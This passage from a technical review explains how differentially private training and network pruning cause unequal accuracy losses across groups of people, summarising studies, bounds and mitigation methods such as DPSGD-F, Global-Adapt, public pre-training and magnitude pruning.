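Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, analyse a small neural network directly, without assuming a convex loss. Their setup has two classes, each with a common and a rare feature. Every input has two patches, one with a feature and the other with random noise that reveals nothing about the class. A class's common and rare features might stand for well-written and badly written versions of a digit.

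Their central quantity is the feature-to-noise ratio, F = ‖u‖/σₙ, where ‖u‖ is the strength of a feature and σₙ is the standard deviation of the privacy noise. For a group that makes up a share γ of the data, the test loss after T steps is, with high probability, at most

L₀ · e^(−a·Λ·γ·‖u‖²·T/m) + b/(√n·γ·Λ) + c·m/(Λ·γ·F).

Here L₀ is the starting loss, n is the number of training examples, m is the number of neurons per class, and a, b and c are unspecified constants. The factor Λ = C/(‖u‖ + σₚ√d) represents clipping, where σₚ is the noise in the input and d is the size of a patch. A smaller Λ means heavier clipping.

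The first term shrinks as training continues, but more slowly for rare groups and weak features. The second comes from the limited amount of data, and the third is the error due to privacy. If two groups have equally strong features but make up 95% and 5% of the data, the third term is 19 times as large for the smaller group.

With a fixed privacy budget, the third term grows with the square root of the number of steps, because longer training requires more noise. The model may need more steps to learn a rare group's feature at all, but each extra step adds to the error from privacy.

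This analysis seems to contradict Tran and colleagues, who expect groups with larger inputs to lose more. In the privacy term, Λ and F appear as a product:

Λ·F = (C/σₙ) · ‖u‖/(‖u‖ + σₚ√d)

A stronger feature raises this product, and so lowers the error, even though it also leads to heavier clipping. More irrelevant noise in the input lowers the product. The theories may therefore apply to different kinds of large input. Large inputs can protect a group when their size comes from a useful feature, but irrelevant variation increases clipping without helping the network learn.

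Xu and Chen tested the theory on 450 artificial training examples. The strongest feature had a strength of 4 and appeared in 44% of the examples, and the weakest had a strength of 0.5 and appeared in 11%. With their values for the input noise, the bound's privacy term is about 13 times as large for the weakest feature as for the strongest. A factor of 4 comes from the weakest feature's smaller share of the data, and the remaining factor of 3.3 comes from its lower strength. In the experiment, groups with weaker features did have higher losses, and the differences grew as the researchers added more privacy noise.

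The evidence from real images is less direct. On MNIST at ε = 3, the digits the private network got wrong were more often badly written, but ordinary networks also make more errors on those. Xu and Chen added borders to CIFAR-10 images and shrank them back to their original size, so the object took up less of the picture. As the padding rose from none to 75%, the private network's accuracy fell from 58% to 46%. A smaller object is harder for any network to recognise, so without the same test on an ordinary network, it is unclear how much of this loss privacy caused.

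The proof assumes that the features have nothing in common, that the batch size grows in proportion to the dataset, and that the network never fits any test example perfectly. Xu and Chen also prove a lower bound on the expected loss, which falls as F rises too, but at a different rate. The gap between the two bounds is wide, so a higher upper bound for one group doesn't prove that its loss is higher.

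The proof also requires every feature to be much stronger than the privacy noise, so it doesn't cover groups that depend on features faint enough for the noise to overwhelm. Private training probably harms these groups the most.

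## Reducing the unequal cost of differential privacy

The easiest ways to reduce the unequal loss of accuracy from differential privacy don't require changing DP-SGD. A developer can start from a better model, use larger batches or choose settings that suit private training. Researchers have also designed versions of DP-SGD that clip gradients differently, which a developer can try if some group still loses too much accuracy.

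### Pre-training on public data

In public pre-training, a developer first trains a model on public data without differential privacy, then fine-tunes it on the private data with DP-SGD. If the model has already learned useful features, its predictions for a small group should be less wrong at the start of fine-tuning. The group's gradients are then smaller, so clipping removes less of them.

Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) tested this on chest X-rays in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*. They pre-trained a network on 14 million ordinary photographs and fine-tuned it on two datasets, CheXpert (224,000 X-rays) and MIMIC-CXR (377,000). The table gives the AUC of the resulting models.

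| Dataset | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 89.97 | 89.24 | 86.34 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 81.14 | 79.53 | 76.40 |

They then divided the MIMIC-CXR patients into groups by age, sex and race, and subtracted each group's AUC from the AUC for all patients. Averaged over 20 runs, these differences were not systematically larger for the private model at ε = 8 than for the non-private model. The results varied more for small groups, but the average change was close to zero for small and large groups alike.

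Pre-training may not be the whole explanation, because Berrada and colleagues found the same pattern in networks they trained from scratch on smaller datasets. They suspect that earlier studies found large disparities because the private models were inaccurate. Their results concern AUC, however, and on the Adult income data private training widened the gap in accuracy but not in AUC. A hospital that turns scores into yes-or-no decisions would still need to check error rates by group.

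In *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) pre-trained a network on MIMIC-CXR, then fine-tuned it on 193,311 chest X-rays from hospital patients to recognise eight findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around a lung. The table gives the loss in performance from differential privacy in points of AUC.

| Age | Training images | AUC without privacy | Cost at ε = 7.89 | Cost at ε = 0.29 |
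|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 4,279 | 91.6 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| 30 to 59 | 42,340 | 91.0 | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| 60 to 69 | 36,882 | 89.7 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| 70 to 79 | 48,864 | 88.7 | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| 80 and over | 21,137 | 88.2 | 2.7 | 6.9 |

The youngest patients were by far the smallest group but lost the least AUC. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues think younger patients' X-rays are easier to read, partly because these patients cooperate better during imaging. Across the eight findings, the loss of AUC had almost no correlation with the number of examples (0.06). The loss tended to be larger for findings that the ordinary model recognised poorly, but with only eight findings, that correlation (0.44) could easily be chance.

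They conclude that private training largely did not amplify discrimination. Their figures support this at moderate privacy, where men and women lost almost the same amount of accuracy and the age groups' losses differed by less than a point. Under strict privacy (ε = 0.29), however, the youngest group, which was small, increased its lead in accuracy over other patients from 4.0 points to 7.1.

In the same study, a network without pre-training learned to detect pancreatic cancer from a second dataset of only 1,625 abdominal CT scans. At ε = 8 the AUC was 99.3, compared with 99.7 without privacy, a difference that could be due to chance. At ε = 0.29, accuracy for the second-oldest quarter of patients was 9.5 points below that of other patients, compared with 0.3 points without privacy. Each quarter had only about 80 test patients, so the size of this gap is uncertain, but it suggests that strict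 privacy is riskier when the dataset is small and the model is not pre-trained.

*Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found only five that examined fairness. Three of the five have the same lead author, who also co-wrote the review, so there is little independent confirmation. One of these three used recordings of disordered speech and found that private training harmed some age groups more than others. Overall accuracy fell from 99.1% to 88.3% at ε = 0.9, even with the help of pre-training on general speech. The good results on X-rays may therefore not carry over to other kinds of medical data.

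### Private fine-tuning of text classifiers

Pre-training is also standard for language models. In *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?*, Islam, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to recognise toxic comments, using the Jigsaw dataset and one from UC Berkeley. They trained only the last layers, which hold 7.6 million of the model's 109 million parameters. They compared the model's results on comments that mention different groups, at privacy budgets from 9 down to 0.5.

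Stricter privacy narrowed the equalized-odds gap, a measure of unfairness, for most groups, but only because the model missed more toxic comments of every kind. On the Berkeley data, the share it caught fell from 62% without privacy to 37% at ε = 0.5. When a model catches few toxic comments about any group, its detection rates can differ less between groups.

The results looked worse when measured by AUC. On Jigsaw at ε = 0.5, AUC fell by 9.7 points for comments mentioning men, 8.1 for those mentioning Black people and 0.8 for those mentioning transgender people. Islam and colleagues count each of these falls as an increase in bias. But AUC over all comments fell by 7.4 points, so most of the loss for the first two groups was a general loss of quality. The smallest groups again did not lose the most, although the result for transgender people is based on only 26 toxic comments in the test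 set.

These experiments used one learning rate and a batch size of 64 at every privacy level, and better settings might have reduced the losses. The study therefore supports the claim that pre-training alone is not enough more strongly than the claim that private language models must be biased.

Xu and Chen, whose theory of small networks relates errors to the strength of each group's features, warn that pre-training may not help if the features in the public data differ greatly from those in the private data. How similar the images look is a poor guide to whether pre-training will help, since Berrada and colleagues got good results on X-rays after pre-training on photographs of things like cars and dolphins. A group whose distinctive features are missing from the public data would probably benefit least. The developer can check by measuring each group's accuracy with and without pre-training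 at the same ε.

The privacy guarantee covers only the people in the fine-tuning data. A model pre-trained on scraped personal photographs can still reveal those photographs, no matter how small ε is during fine-tuning.

### Larger batches

A larger batch reduces the effect of the noise DP-SGD adds, but it also samples each person's data more often, which uses up the privacy budget faster. To keep ε fixed, the noise level σ must grow roughly in proportion to the batch size and to the square root of the number of steps.

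Suppose a developer training on a version of MNIST with few 8s raises the batch size from 256 to 1,024 and keeps ε and the number of epochs fixed. The number of steps falls to a quarter of what it was, so σ has to double, from 0.8 to 1.6. An average batch now contains about nine 8s instead of two. With four times as many 8s and twice the noise, the 8s' signal is twice as strong relative to the noise in each step.

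Taking a quarter as many steps cancels this gain over the whole run, because noise partly averages out across steps. Large batches still seem to help in practice. Berrada and colleagues ranked them second in importance among four changes that improved overall accuracy. The first was making networks work well without batch normalization, a common component that mixes information between examples and so prevents DP-SGD from limiting each example's influence.

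They did not separately measure how larger batches affected the gaps between groups. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that larger batches narrowed the gap on MNIST but also raised ε. In ordinary training, very large batches hurt the worse-off group on some datasets. A developer should therefore retune the learning rate for each batch size and compare the groups at equal ε.

### Tuning the private model itself

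De Oliveira and colleagues argued in 2023 that much of the unequal harm came from reusing settings chosen for non-private training. When they tuned the private models separately, privacy did not necessarily make the models less fair. If this held generally, a developer could solve the problem by tuning the private model for accuracy, without group labels.

Their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. They measured gaps in AUC, whereas most earlier studies measured gaps in accuracy. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* re-analysed their results and found that, with the reused settings, private training significantly widened the AUC gap on only two of five datasets. Tuning therefore often had little widening to undo, and on Adult it did not undo the widening in the AUC gap.

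The paper's experiments tried up to 384 combinations of settings for each of six datasets, and the results were mixed for both AUC and accuracy. Private training with reused settings widened the AUC gap on four datasets. Tuning the settings removed this increase on COMPAS, narrowed the gap on CelebA portraits, and made no significant difference on the employment data or MNIST.

On CelebA, tuning narrowed the gap in AUC but not in accuracy, so a developer could draw opposite conclusions depending on the metric. On the employment data, tuning improved none of the fairness measures. Tuning only the clipping limit did not reliably help either.

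Tuning is still useful because it improved overall accuracy and made the accuracy gaps more predictable. Private models with similarly high accuracy tended to have similar gaps. But some of the settings that worked best in ordinary training produced private models with low accuracy and wide gaps. Adding a fairness criterion to the search would probably have helped little, because the most accurate private models differed little in fairness.

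### Tuning uses up privacy too

Every trial in a search trains on the private data, and the choice of a winner depends on the records in that data. The simplest way to account for several private computations on the same data is to add up their ε values. By that rule, 384 trials at ε = 5 would have a total ε of 1,920, which gives no meaningful protection. Tighter accounting gives far smaller totals, but a developer who reports only the ε of the winning run still leaves out part of the privacy loss.

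Settings borrowed from a model trained without differential privacy can also reveal private data, because that model was trained on the same data with no limit on what its best settings could reveal. Private search methods extend the privacy guarantee to cover the search for settings, but researchers still need to make them work with standard practices such as cross-validation.

Tuning may pose little privacy risk in practice. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* cites a 2024 study in which tuning leaked hardly any information when the attacker could not interfere with validation. That result covers only known attacks, but differential privacy is meant to protect against unknown ones as well. A developer can limit the privacy loss from tuning by choosing most settings on a similar public dataset and comparing only a few on the private one.

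### A separate clipping limit for each group

DPSGD-F, the method that Xu and colleagues designed, gives a higher clipping limit to groups in which more examples have long gradients. Each training step works as follows:

1. For each group in the batch, count how many gradients are longer than a base limit C₀ and how many are not.
2. Add random noise to these counts, because they also reveal something about the people in the batch.
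3. Calculate a clipping limit Cₖ for each group k.
4. Clip each example's gradient to the limit for its group.
5. Add noise in proportion to the highest of the limits, and move the parameters.

The formula for the third step is

Cₖ = C₀ · (1 + (mₖ/bₖ)/(m/b)),

where mₖ of the group's bₖ examples have long gradients, and m of all b examples in the batch do. Suppose C₀ is 1, all 6 minority examples have long gradients, and so do 120 of the 250 majority examples. The minority's limit is then 3.0 and the majority's is 2.0.

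On MNIST with few 8s, this reduced the drop in accuracy caused by differential privacy from 68.1 points to 4.3 for the 8s, and from 7.1 points to 2.8 for the 2s. Raising the limit to 5 for everyone worked less well, as accuracy on the 8s still dropped by 11.0 points. On the original Adult data, the drop shrank from 7.4 points to 2.9 for men and from 2.8 to 1.6 for women.

Xu and colleagues also tried a simpler method that weights each group by the inverse of its size. On MNIST it equalised the accuracy losses at about 15 points each, which more than doubled the loss for the 2s. On Adult it changed nothing. On the Dutch census data with fewer women, it raised women's accuracy 2.5 points above the ordinary model's but increased men's accuracy loss from 8.6 points to 14.2. Weighting by size fails when group size isn't the main reason for the unequal losses.

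DPSGD-F sets each group's clipping limit using the share of its gradients that exceed a base limit, C₀, but ignores how far they exceed it. If every gradient in the batch exceeds C₀, all groups get the same limit, even if the minority's gradients are six times as long as the majority's. C₀ therefore has to be high enough that the groups differ in the share of gradients that exceed it.

The counts can also be unreliable for very small groups. In the MNIST experiment, an average batch had about two images of the digit 8, while the noise added to each count had a standard deviation of 8. The method still worked well, but the limit for the 8s in any one batch must have been imprecise.

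### Scaling all gradients by the same factor

DPSGD-Global-Adapt takes a different approach. Esipova and colleagues argue that clipping does most of its harm by turning the combined gradient away from some groups. Shrinking every gradient by the same factor would leave that direction unchanged. Their method builds on an earlier one, DPSGD-Global, and each step works as follows:

1. Take the current estimate Z of the longest gradient in the batch.
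2. Multiply every gradient of length Z or less by C₀/Z.
3. Clip any longer gradient to the length C₀. The earlier method discarded these gradients, which could remove a small group entirely.
4. Add noise in proportion to C₀, and move the parameters.
5. Count how many gradients were longer than τ·Z, where τ is a tolerance chosen by the developer, and add noise to the count.
6. Replace Z with Z · exp(−a + s), where s is the noisy count divided by the batch size and a sets how fast Z shrinks when no gradient is too long.

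In the earlier batch of 256, 3 minority gradients had a length of 12 and 253 majority gradients had a length of 2. With C₀ = 1 and Z = 12, the method divides every gradient by 12. If each group's gradients all point the same way, the minority's add up to 3 and the majority's to about 42. The minority keeps its original 6.6% share of the total, which ordinary clipping would have cut to 1.2%.

This method weakens the overall signal. Ordinary clipping would have left the majority with a total of 253, with the same amount of noise. The developer can raise the learning rate to make up for the shorter steps, but this also increases the noise.

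Esipova and colleagues compared the methods on a version of MNIST with few 8s (ε = 5.90) and on recognising gender in CelebA portraits (ε = 2.49), where the smaller group was people wearing glasses. The table gives average accuracy over five seeds.

| Training | 2s | 8s | No glasses | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 98.0% | 84.3% | 95.8% | 89.7% |
| DP-SGD | 89.0% | 26.3% | 86.5% | 74.0% |
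| DPSGD-F | 89.5% | 59.3% | 91.8% | 79.7% |
| DPSGD-Global-Adapt | 92.0% | 65.5% | 94.2% | 84.5% |

Global-Adapt was the best private method for every group in the table. However, its result for the 8s was still 18.8 points below the ordinary network's, a gap three times as large as the one for the 2s.

The ranking is less certain than it appears in the table, because the comparison used one fixed set of hyperparameters. DPSGD-F lowered accuracy on the 8s by 25 points in this comparison, but by only 4.3 in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. In that experiment, plain DP-SGD with a clipping limit of 5 lowered it by only 11 points, less than Global-Adapt did in this comparison. The networks were different, so the figures don't show which method is better, but plain DP-SGD can clearly do better than 26.3% on this task.

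*Private and Fair Machine Learning* tested Global-Adapt across many settings. On Adult, CelebA and the employment data, it beat plain DP-SGD in most settings. On COMPAS it made little difference and sometimes lowered accuracy, and on MNIST it occasionally widened the gap. When the researchers reused settings from ordinary training, Global-Adapt significantly narrowed the accuracy gap on Adult and CelebA. When they tuned both methods, it significantly narrowed the gap on CelebA and MNIST, but not on Adult. Global-Adapt rarely did harm, so it is reasonable to try, but a developer can't assume it will help.

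The update rule for Z may be one reason. Esipova and colleagues show that, with high probability, at most a·B + 2σ₂ gradients in a batch of B exceed τ·Z, where σ₂ is the noise in the count. They used a σ₂ about ten times the ordinary noise level, or about 8 on MNIST, so this guarantee allows at least 16 such gradients per batch. An average batch of 256 would have only two or three images of the digit 8. The method could keep clipping the gradients of all these images unless τ is low enough to keep Z well above most gradients.

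### Which methods need group labels

DPSGD-F, weighting by group size, and the fairness constraint that Tran and colleagues add to training all require a group label for every person in the training data. Collecting these labels may be illegal, and it creates another sensitive record that could leak. Pre-training, larger batches, tuning for accuracy and Global-Adapt need no group labels during training, which is a good reason to try them first.

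Developers still need labels for a test set to find out whether any of these methods worked. If they add a fairness criterion to the search for settings, they also need labels for the validation set.

### When a group loses both accuracy and privacy

The ε of a private model is an upper limit on everyone's privacy loss, and many people lose less. DP-SGD adds the same noise whether a person's gradient is long or short. With a clipping limit of 1 and a noise level of 0.8, the noise in any one direction is four times as large as a gradient of length 0.2, but smaller than a gradient of length 1. People whose data the model predicts well have short gradients, so the noise hides them better.

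A group for which the model is less accurate can therefore also get weaker privacy protection. Yu and colleagues reported in 2022 that this tended to happen.

DPSGD-F evens out the loss of accuracy by explicitly giving the majority more privacy than the minority. In the example with clipping limits of 3.0 for the minority and 2.0 for the majority, the noise is large enough to hide a gradient of length 3.0. By Xu and colleagues' calculation, the majority's ε is then two-thirds of the minority's, so if the model's stated ε is 6, the majority's is about 4.

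Naidu (2026), in *Privacy Cost as Equity Input*, argues that unequal exposure is a harm in itself and that audits of accuracy or approval rates can't detect it. Naidu estimates each group's exposure by its overfitting gap, which is the model's accuracy on the group's training data minus its accuracy on new data from that group. A model that has memorised a group's examples does better on them than on new ones, and an attacker can use that difference to guess who was in the training data. With one simple attack, the attacker guesses correctly at most 50% of the time plus half the gap. If accuracy is 90% on training data and 86% on new data, that limit is 52%.

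Naidu then divides each group's rate of positive predictions by its overfitting gap and compares the ratios, reasoning that a group with more exposure should get more benefit. If two groups have approval rates of 30% and 20% and overfitting gaps of 2 and 4 points, their ratios are 15 and 5, because the second group gets less benefit and has more exposure.

On COMPAS, at ε of 1 or more, African-American defendants had greater exposure and were also more often predicted to reoffend. The demographic parity gap hardly changed with ε and did not reflect the difference in exposure. On Adult, the demographic parity gap between races was smallest at ε values of 5 and 10, but Naidu's ratios were closest to equal without differential privacy.

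The Adult result shows why the ratio should not be used to choose a privacy level. Training without privacy generally exposes everyone more, even if it spreads the exposure more evenly relative to the benefits. At ε = 0.1, the overfitting gaps were so close to zero that the ratio mostly reflected an arbitrary minimum in the formula. The bound also covers only one kind of attack, and stronger ones may succeed more often. Publishing each group's overfitting gap next to its accuracy would reveal a double disadvantage without relying on Naidu's idea of fair compensation.

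### Limits that no training method can remove

According to Islam and colleagues, Cummings and colleagues (2019) showed that a model trained under the strictest form of differential privacy, in which δ is zero, cannot achieve perfect equal opportunity between groups. The definition of differential privacy suggests why. If a procedure produces some model with probability p on one dataset, it must produce the same model with probability at least e^(−ε)·p on a dataset that differs in one record. After n changed records, the probability is at least e^(−n·ε)·p, which is tiny but never zero.

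If the procedure can produce a model for one population, it can therefore produce that model for any other population of the same size, including one where the model treats the groups unequally. Only a trivial model, such as one that approves everybody, satisfies equal opportunity exactly on every dataset. The result has limited practical importance because the probability of producing the unequal model could be as low as e^(−1,000) with ε = 1 and 1,000 changed records, and a developer can accept a small gap where perfect equality is impossible. Cummings and colleagues also proposed a private method that is approximately fair.

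Rare cases set a limit that matters more in practice. Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) proved a result of this kind for data with many small subpopulations, where a learner that is private and accurate overall cannot also be accurate on the rare ones. The bound on memorisation gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose that 30% of a group's test cases resemble exactly one training example each, and that nothing else in the data helps with them. With δ again negligible, those single examples can raise the group's accuracy by at most

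30 · (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) points.

At ε = 0.5 the formula allows 7.3 of a possible 30 points, and no change to clipping or batch size can raise that limit. To raise it, the developer would have to collect more examples of the rare cases, find public data that contain them or accept a larger ε. At ε = 8 the formula allows almost all of the 30 points, so a large loss at that budget is a sign that better training could still help.

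## Pruning a network and who loses accuracy

A trained network may be too large or too slow for the phone or camera that has to run it. Pruning shrinks the network by setting many of its weights to zero. The network's sparsity is the share of its weights that are zero. A pruned image classifier can be nearly as accurate overall as the original but lose much more accuracy on some kinds of images or some groups of people than on others.

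### How magnitude pruning works

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. Suppose a layer has four weights: 0.9, −0.5, 0.08 and −0.06. Pruning to 50% sparsity sets the last two to zero. This moves the weights a distance of √(0.08² + 0.06²) = 0.1, less than removing any other pair would. The method doesn't account for which examples depend on a weight, so it removes small weights even when they matter only for a rare group.

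Removing most of the weights at once would usually ruin the network, so developers prune gradually and keep training in between. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks for 10,000 steps and pruned every 500 steps between steps 1,000 and 9,000. This left the last 1,000 steps for the remaining weights to adjust. In some versions of the method, a removed weight can return if later training makes it large again.

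Per-layer pruning ranks weights within each layer, while global pruning ranks all the network's weights together and so can remove far more from some layers than from others. Structured pruning removes whole neurons or filters instead of single weights, which makes a network faster on ordinary hardware. Pruning single weights leaves zeros scattered through the network, and these save time only with software or chips that can skip them.

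### The images on which pruning changes the answer

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each level of sparsity on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. For each class, they tested whether its accuracy had changed by more or less than overall accuracy. They also looked for changed images, meaning test images on which the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks differed from that of 30 unpruned ones. For comparison, they tested quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits.

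| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes affected | Changed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% sparsity | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% sparsity | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% sparsity | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% sparsity | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit weights, fixed point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

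The researchers counted a class as affected if its p-value was 0.05 or less. With 1,000 classes, about 50 would pass that test by chance, so the 68 that passed at 30% sparsity are weak evidence of any effect. The 637 that passed at 90% are far too many to be explained by chance. Some classes gained accuracy relative to the average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated than the gains.

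The counts of changed images also include some noise. Storing weights with 16 bits lowered accuracy by only 0.03 points, yet the majority answer changed for 2,019 images. The vote was probably close on many of these, so two sets of 30 networks could easily have different majority answers even without compression. If so, only about 3,100 of the 5,136 changes at 90% sparsity are due to pruning.

Changed images were already hard for the unpruned network to classify. It correctly classified 39.8% of the changed images found at 90% sparsity, compared with 76.8% of all test images. To find out why, Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without telling them which ones had changed.

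| Description | Changed images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or inadequate label | 20.1% | 8.9% |
| Several objects | 59.2% | 39.5% |
| Needs a fine distinction between similar classes | 43.6% | 8.9% |
| Abstract depiction, such as a cartoon | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| Blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted | 13.7% | 14.4% |

A pruned network can therefore change its answer without becoming less useful. For example, if a photograph shows both a canoe and a paddle but its label mentions only one, switching to the other counts as an error. The large difference for similar classes is more worrying, because telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab takes the kind of detail that a network learns from few examples.

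Pruned networks were also less accurate on poor-quality images. At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell from 69.5% to 64.1% on images with altered brightness and from 42.2% to 25.3% on images with one type of speckled noise. Pruning could therefore reduce accuracy for people who use cheap cameras or take pictures in bad light by more than a test on clean photographs would suggest.

### Hair colour in photographs of celebrities

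Hooker and colleagues then studied groups of people by training ResNet-18 networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA. Blond women make up 14% of the training images and blond men only 0.85%. Pruning to 95% sparsity reduced overall accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%. The table gives error rates before and after pruning. A false positive is a person without blond hair whom the network labels blond, and a false negative is a blond person whom it labels not blond.

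| Group | All errors | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.30% → 6.61% | 2.73% → 3.08% | 22.03% → 29.57% |
| Women | 7.15% → 8.92% | 4.12% → 4.39% | 19.09% → 26.78% |
| Men | 2.37% → 2.95% | 0.93% → 1.39% | 62.65% → 67.92% |
| Young men | 2.28% → 2.47% | 0.81% → 0.86% | 60.45% → 66.02% |
| Older men | 2.50% → 3.73% | 1.12% → 2.25% | 66.87% → 71.53% |

The paper emphasises the relative increases in the false positive rate, which were 49.54% for men and only 6.32% for women. In absolute terms, the rate for men rose by about half a percentage point. Out of 10,000 men without blond hair, the original network would label 93 as blond and the pruned one 139, so the error remained rare. Those 46 extra errors would be minor in an app that sorts photographs but serious if each one led to a police stop.

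Men had the larger increase in false positives on both measures, but women fared worse on other measures. Women's overall error rate rose by 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for men, although both increases were about a quarter of the original rate. The share of blond women that the network missed rose by 7.7 points, compared with 5.3 for blond men. However, the original network already missed 63% of blond men, so it had less accuracy to lose on them.

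Almost all of the men's additional false positives came from older men, whose rate doubled while the rate for young men barely changed, a difference that an audit by sex alone would have missed.

Hooker and colleagues link the unequal errors to how few blond men the data contains. That could explain why the network misses so many of them, but a network that had lost the ability to recognize a rare group should label fewer men blond, not more. Grey hair that looks blond may partly explain the result among older men, though the experiment did not test this.

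Quantization changed fewer predictions than pruning. Two kinds of 8-bit quantization changed the predictions for 404 and 414 images, while pruning changed them for 555 at 30% sparsity and 3,229 at 90%. Accuracy was 94.65% with both kinds of quantization. The paper reports error rates by sex and age only for pruned networks, so it is unclear who was in the images that quantization affected.

The counts are also more reliable as a ranking than as exact numbers. Each image has only two possible answers, so for every changed image, at least half the networks in one of the two sets must be wrong. The paper reports 8,754 changed images out of about 20,000 at 99% sparsity. That would require the two sets' average error rates to add up to at least 22%, but they add up to 14%.

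### A bound on each group's added loss

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offer a mathematical explanation. If Δ is the change in the weights, a standard approximation gives the loss that pruning adds for group a:

added loss(a) ≈ gₐ·Δ + ½ · ΔᵀHₐΔ

Here gₐ is the gradient of the group's loss before pruning, and Hₐ is its Hessian, the table of second derivatives that also appeared in the analysis of private training. The first term is largest when the change points along the gradient, and the second when it points in the direction in which the loss curves most sharply. Assuming the worst in both cases gives an upper bound:

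added loss(a) ≤ ‖gₐ‖ · ‖Δ‖ + ½ · λₐ · ‖Δ‖² + terms of order ‖Δ‖³,

where λₐ is the largest eigenvalue of Hₐ and measures the curvature in that sharpest direction.

Suppose pruning changes the weights by a length of 0.1, as in the example with four weights, and ignore the last terms. For a group with a gradient of length 0.05 and an eigenvalue of 2, the bound is

0.05 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 0.015.

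For a group with a gradient of length 0.6 and an eigenvalue of 10, it is

0.6 × 0.1 + ½ × 10 × 0.1² = 0.11,

about seven times as much. With heavier pruning and a change of 0.2, the bounds rise to 0.05 and 0.32.

Tran and colleagues also show why a small group tends to have a long gradient. Training stops improving the average loss when the overall gradient is zero. With two groups that make up shares p₁ and p₂ of the data, this means

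p₁·g₁ + p₂·g₂ = 0,

so the smaller group's gradient is longer by the ratio of the group sizes. Gradients of 0.05 and 0.6 would fit groups that make up 92% and 8% of the data.

The eigenvalue tends to be large when a network's predictions for a group's examples have low confidence. Low confidence also made examples more sensitive to the noise in private training. A small change in the weights can switch a low-confidence prediction to the wrong label but is unlikely to change a high-confidence one.

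The bound limits how much pruning can harm a group, but a group with a higher bound can still be harmed less than one with a lower bound, or even benefit. The proof about group sizes shows how this can happen. The two weighted gradients cancel, so they point in opposite directions, and the first term of the approximation is positive for one group and negative for the other. The proof does not determine which group gets the harmful sign. The bound also applies to loss rather than accuracy, and the terms it leaves vague may be large when pruning removes most of a network.

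Tran and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to classify the ethnicity of faces in UTKFace, where 42% of the images are labelled White and 7% Others. As expected, heavier pruning sharply reduced accuracy for Others, which already had large gradients and low accuracy before pruning. Accuracy for White held steady, then rose at high sparsity.

But in this task, the label the network predicts is also the person's group. If a pruned network defaults to the most common label, as some private models defaulted to common answers, it automatically becomes more accurate for White faces and less accurate for the group with the rarest label. The result therefore does not show that pruning would reduce accuracy for the same people if the network were estimating their age.

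The pattern did not appear in another of the paper's experiments, where the network predicted ethnicity and the groups were defined by age. Without any remedy, the gap between the best and worst age groups was 17.9 points at 30% sparsity and 13.4 points at 90%. The network was small and only about 55% accurate, so this is weak evidence that pruning narrows gaps, but it does count against the claim that heavier pruning always widens them.

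### Separating class size from class complexity

A rare class can also be difficult, so its accuracy may drop because of its rarity, its difficulty or both. Paganini (2020), in *Prune Responsibly*, tried to separate these causes using 120,906 networks and eight image datasets, which gave almost a million measurements of per-class accuracy. Each round of pruning removed 20% of the remaining weights and was followed by retraining, so 20 rounds leave about 1% of the weights (0.8²⁰).

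Paganini fitted a regression that predicts a class's accuracy after pruning. It accounts for the network's sparsity, the class's accuracy before pruning, the dataset, the type of network and the pruning method. Paganini measured class size as the class's share of the training data minus the average share, and complexity as the entropy of the pixel values, which is zero for an image in a single shade and 8 bits if 256 shades are equally common.

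With ten classes, a class that supplies 5% of the data instead of 10% has a predicted accuracy about 6 points lower, even if it started at the same accuracy as the others. Each additional bit of entropy lowers predicted accuracy by about 2.4 points.

These figures are averages over all levels of sparsity. The regression does not include any growth in the effect of class size as pruning gets heavier, so it cannot show how fast the disadvantage increases. Several datasets, such as CIFAR-10, have classes of equal size, so they add nothing to the estimate for class size. Pixel entropy is a crude measure of difficulty, since a plain photograph of an unusual bird has low entropy but may be hard to classify.

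Paganini also found harm that did not show up in group averages. QMNIST is a set of handwritten digits that records who wrote each one. The writers fall into three groups, one of high school students and two of staff at a US standards agency. Pruning a small network to about 98.6% sparsity reduced overall accuracy from 97% to 78%, with similar losses in all three groups. But accuracy on one writer's digits fell from 100% to 47.7%.

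The slant of the handwriting was part of the explanation. Before pruning, accuracy hardly depended on how slanted a writer's digits were. After pruning, accuracy was clearly lower for writers with slanted digits, because the network had lost some of its ability to allow for slant. A developer who compared only students with staff would not have noticed this effect.

### Moderate and extreme sparsity

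In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion about moderate pruning. They trained ResNet-18 on CelebA to predict 40 attributes at once, such as smiling or wavy hair, and pruned it to between 80% and 99.5% sparsity. Average accuracy was 90.4% without pruning and slightly higher at every level of sparsity. At 99.5% sparsity, the network needed 25 times fewer calculations and, with software designed for sparse networks, processed about three times as many images per second.

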